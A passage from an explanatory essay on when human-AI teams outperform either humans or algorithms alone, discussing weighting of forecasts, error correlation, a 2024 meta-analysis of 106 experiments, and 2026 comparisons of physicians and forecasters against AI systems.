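The doctors rely on the right source more often than not in both versions, but the team beats the algorithm only in the second. In general, for the team to do better, the doctors' influence has to be concentrated enough on the cases where the algorithm is weak to make up for their larger average error. This can happen even if the same patients are difficult for both the doctors and the algorithm.

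The result about constant influence doesn't contradict the coat example, where a fixed weight of 0.82 on the algorithm beats both forecasters, because the two use different assumptions about the team's loss. If the manager is 6 coats too high and the algorithm 6 too low, their average is exactly right, but Donahue and colleagues' assumption rules out such cancelling. Their results therefore suit choices between two answers better than estimates on a scale.

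They also show that a team that beats both members on average must do worse than the person alone on at least one type of case. In the version with large differences, the doctors' error on the second type rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the types correspond to groups of patients, the average improves while results for one group get worse.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when they were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Teams lost accuracy in tasks that involved making decisions, and did significantly better in tasks that involved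 creating content.

We would expect these losses if people gave their own judgement too much weight, since this habit is most harmful when the AI is better. The average of −0.23 is now mainly of historical interest, because it depends on how often the AI was better than the people in those experiments. The separate results for cases where the AI was better and cases where people were better are more likely to apply to current systems.

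The newer studies add that people may still have had something to contribute despite a loss of this kind. The fact-checkers would have counted as a failed team, because they were less accurate with the AI's help than the AI was alone. Dividing the cases let the same people and AI do better together than either did alone. This is not always possible. The fact-checking paper by Agarwal and colleagues describes a 2025 study by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which people had no knowledge that the AI lacked. In that study, a plain recommendation from the AI worked better than a full probability, and automation would have worked better still.

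### Two comparisons from 2026

Recent results are often reported as a contest between people and AI, but the score alone is little help in deciding how much weight the human deserves. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

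A physician who cannot tell when the system is wrong should follow it every time on both kinds of case. A physician who can sometimes tell may improve on the system, but how much is an open question and depends on how the physician's errors overlap with the system's.

| Cases | Only the physician right, lowest possible | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0% | 6% | 17% |
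| Emergency | 0% | 9% | 20% |

A perfect chooser between the two diagnoses would do no better than the system's 83% if physicians solve only hard cases that the system also solves, but would be right every time if they solve every case that it misses. Cases that are hard for one are probably hard for the other too, so the chooser's accuracy may well be lower than it would be if their errors were independent.

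Even if the physician's and the system's errors are independent, overriding the system is risky. On the very hard cases, the system alone is right almost nine times as often as the physician alone. To break even, physicians would have to be almost nine times as likely to override the system when only they are right as when only the system is right. On the emergency cases, the ratio is about 4.5. A specialist, or a doctor with information about the patient that the system lacks, could have much better odds than these averages.

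For the other comparison, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. If the two teams' squared errors are also about equal, a weighted average of their forecasts should give each team about half the weight, however correlated their errors are. Always following the bots would then be a mistake if the professionals' forecasts were free.

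Always following the algorithm is a bigger mistake when its errors are less correlated with those of human forecasters. Averaging two equally accurate sources cuts the squared error by 35% if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, but by only 5% if it is 0.9. Forecasters share a lot of error, because an unlikely event surprises everyone when it happens. If the correlation is near 0.9, an organisation could reasonably use the bots alone and save the cost of ten professionals.

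One half would be too much weight to give most individual forecasters, who are less accurate than a team of ten professionals. It may soon be wrong for the professionals too. Their lead over the bots was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier, so a weight based on the older record would now give the bots too little weight.
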